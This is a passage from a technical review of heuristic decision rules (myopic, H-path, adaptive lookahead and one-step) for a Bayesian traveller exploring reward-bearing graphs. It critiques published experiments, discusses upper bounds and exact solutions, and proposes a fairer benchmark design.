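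This experiment does not measure expected net gain under the traveller's own beliefs, which is what the traveller aims to maximise. Every graph uses the same reward function, which is far from a typical draw from the prior. On the largest and densest graphs, rewards have a standard deviation of roughly 700, whereas the traveller's prior standard deviation is only 1 if the signal variance is 1. The prior mean, however, is exactly right for each graph, as it was on the five-node map. The results therefore show how the rules perform for a traveller who knows the average but is badly overconfident about everything else.

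As on the five-node map, there was also little to learn about costs. For two randomly chosen edges with no end in common, the chance that their costs have a correlation above 0.1 is about 1 per cent. If each edge's feature had been its length, the traveller could have learned from a few crossings how cost depends on distance.

The myopic policy is a weak baseline because it cannot go back through visited nodes. A simple improvement is to score every unvisited node by its estimated reward minus the estimated cost of the cheapest walk there, and to head for the node with the highest score. On the five-node map, a traveller using this rule would begin with the myopic walk 1-5-3-2 and then return through node 1 to node 4. The traveller would earn 212.84, or 97 per cent of the clairvoyant's net gain, compared with 98 per cent for the H-path and certainty-equivalent policies. Most of those two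 policies' advantage over the myopic policy on that map therefore comes from being able to pass through visited nodes.

None of the four rules accounts for future learning. Adding rollout with a route-planning base policy would show whether planning for future observations helps a traveller more than it helped in Brown and Smith's oil field.

Caballero and colleagues compare the rules with the myopic policy because finding the clairvoyant's best walk becomes intractable on larger graphs. An upper bound on that walk is much easier to compute. The traveller has to enter each new node by some edge, so the clairvoyant's net gain can be no higher than

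$$\sum_j\max\{0,\;r_j-c_{\min}(j)\},$$

where $j$ ranges over all nodes except the start and $c_{\min}(j)$ is the cost of the cheapest edge to $j$. On the five-node map, this gives about 223.5, less than 2 per cent above the clairvoyant's 219.60.

Exact methods may also be practical on graphs of 80 nodes. *A revisited branch-and-cut algorithm for large-scale orienteering problems* (Kobeaga and Merino, 2020) tests an exact algorithm on 258 instances of the orienteering problem with up to 7,397 nodes. Such algorithms give an upper bound on the optimal value even when they cannot finish. The algorithm would need changes, because the orienteering problem limits distance instead of subtracting it from the reward and requires a closed tour.

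### Rewards drawn from the traveller's prior

The follow-up by Banks and colleagues removes some of these problems. They drew the rewards and costs of 100 networks from a prior distribution and tested every rule on the same networks. When the traveller's prior means are accurate, its average net gain on these networks estimates the expected utility it is trying to maximise.

Costs also matter more in this experiment. A node at position $(x,y)$ on the 6 × 6 grid has an expected reward of $x+y$, and the expected cost of an edge is about half the average expected reward at its two ends. For example, moving from (3, 3) to (3, 4) has an expected reward of 7 and an expected cost of 3.25. Rewards and costs are correlated, and the traveller is uncertain about the covariances.

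Banks and colleagues compared the myopic policy, the H-path policy with $H=3$ and a new rule that adapts how far it looks ahead. After each observation, the traveller finds the largest percentage change in any of its estimates. It considers only the next move if that change is above 20 per cent, two moves if it is between 10 and 20 per cent, three if it is between 5 and 10 per cent, and four if it is below 5 per cent. The idea is that long plans are not worth making while the estimates are changing a lot.

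The new rule did better than the myopic policy in all conditions. It earned less than H-path but took far less time. The variance analysis implies that the best and worst of the three rules differ by 6 to 7 on average across all conditions, including those with an opponent who reduces rewards. Travellers earned about 70 on average without an opponent and 30 to 40 with one, so this gap is roughly 14 per cent of average earnings. It is smaller than the smallest gain that Caballero and colleagues report for H-path on random graphs.

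The test still doesn't include an upper bound, a certainty-equivalent planner or a rule that anticipates learning. Banks and colleagues chose the thresholds of 5, 10 and 20 per cent by trying values on the same road network, and they note that other graphs may need different thresholds.

### Comparing a heuristic with the best policy

An upper bound can be loose, so a low score against it does not prove that a heuristic is poor. Comparing the heuristic with the optimal policy avoids this difficulty, but requires a problem that a computer can solve exactly. Cashore, Kumarga and Frazier (2016) present such a problem in *Multi-Step Bayesian Optimization for One-Dimensional Feasibility Determination*. Their agent samples an unknown function on a line, then classifies every point as above or below a threshold. Its reward is the share of the line it classifies correctly, minus a cost $c$ for each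 sample.

The prior is a Markov process, so each sample makes the two sides of the line independent and splits the problem in two, as in Krause and Guestrin's chains. If the agent has sampled the points $x_1<\dots<x_m$, including both ends of the interval, the value of its position is

$$V=\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}V_{[x_i,x_{i+1}]},$$

where each term depends only on the readings at the two ends of that segment. If the process also behaves the same way everywhere on the line, a segment needs just three numbers to describe it: its length and the two readings. A computer can tabulate the optimal value for a fine grid of these numbers, starting with the shortest segments.

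Cashore and colleagues used this table to evaluate a one-step rule, which takes the sample with the highest expected immediate improvement in classification and stops when no sample is worth its cost. They drew the true functions from the agent's prior, either Brownian motion or a process that jumps at random times, and ran both the one-step rule and the optimal policy 100,000 times. The one-step rule achieved at least 98 per cent of the optimal value at every cost they tried.

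They also derived an upper bound for an agent with a fixed number of samples $T$. Let $V(\lambda)$ be the optimal value when each sample costs $\lambda$. An agent that takes exactly $T$ samples pays $\lambda T$ in that problem and cannot do better than $V(\lambda)$, so its reward before costs is at most

$$V(\lambda)+\lambda T.$$

For instance, if the optimal value is 0.80 when samples cost 0.02 each, an agent with five samples can correctly classify at most 0.80 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.90 of the line on average. The tightest bound comes from the sample cost $\lambda$ that makes this sum smallest. For budgets of 1 to 10 samples, the one-step rule came close to that bound.

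The result suggests that looking one step ahead can be enough to value information well. But this agent can sample anywhere and earns a reward only for its final classification, so the result does not apply to a traveller who has to cross visited nodes to reach new ones. The exact solution is also unavailable for a squared-exponential prior, because that prior does not split in this way.

*Adaptive Frontier Exploration on Graphs with Applications to Network-Based Disease Testing* (Choo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem closer to the traveller's. The agent can test only people connected to someone it has already tested, and each result changes the estimates for that person's contacts. If the network has no cycles and beliefs follow its edges, an index rule is optimal. Each test then affects beliefs only about people further along that branch, so the agent can evaluate the branches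 separately.

The rule also works as a heuristic on networks with cycles. In a simulation of HIV testing on a real sexual contact network, it found nearly all infected people after testing half the population, while the other methods found about 80 per cent. But the agent can move between branches at no cost, so this problem does not test route planning either.

### A fairer test for the traveller

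A similar comparison is possible for the traveller on small maps. Suppose the traveller knows the edge costs, there are ten unvisited nodes, and the Gaussian process rewards are rounded to three levels. A belief state then consists of the traveller's position and, for each node, either its observed level or the fact that it is unvisited. There are at most

$$11\times4^{10}\approx11.5\text{ million}$$

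such states, few enough for a computer to solve the Bellman recursion exactly. This would show how much each heuristic loses, and how much of the loss comes from poor route planning and how much from ignoring future learning. Unknown costs would increase the number of states quickly, so those maps would have to be smaller.

On larger maps, the experimenters could compare each rule with the clairvoyant's value or an upper bound on it. They should draw rewards and costs from the traveller's prior to measure expected utility, then repeat the test with a wrong prior mean, length scale or signal variance to see which rules are robust. Costs should be large enough relative to rewards that visiting every node is often a mistake.

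Each rule should be tuned on graphs not used in the comparison and should get the same computing time per decision. The rules should include the myopic policy with return trips and at least one form of rollout. Using the same maps for all rules would reduce the effect of luck, but the number of maps still matters. In the experiment by Banks and colleagues, net gains had a standard deviation of about 11 within each condition. With that much variation, reliably detecting a difference of 2 between two rules would take about 500 maps per rule if each rule ran on different maps.
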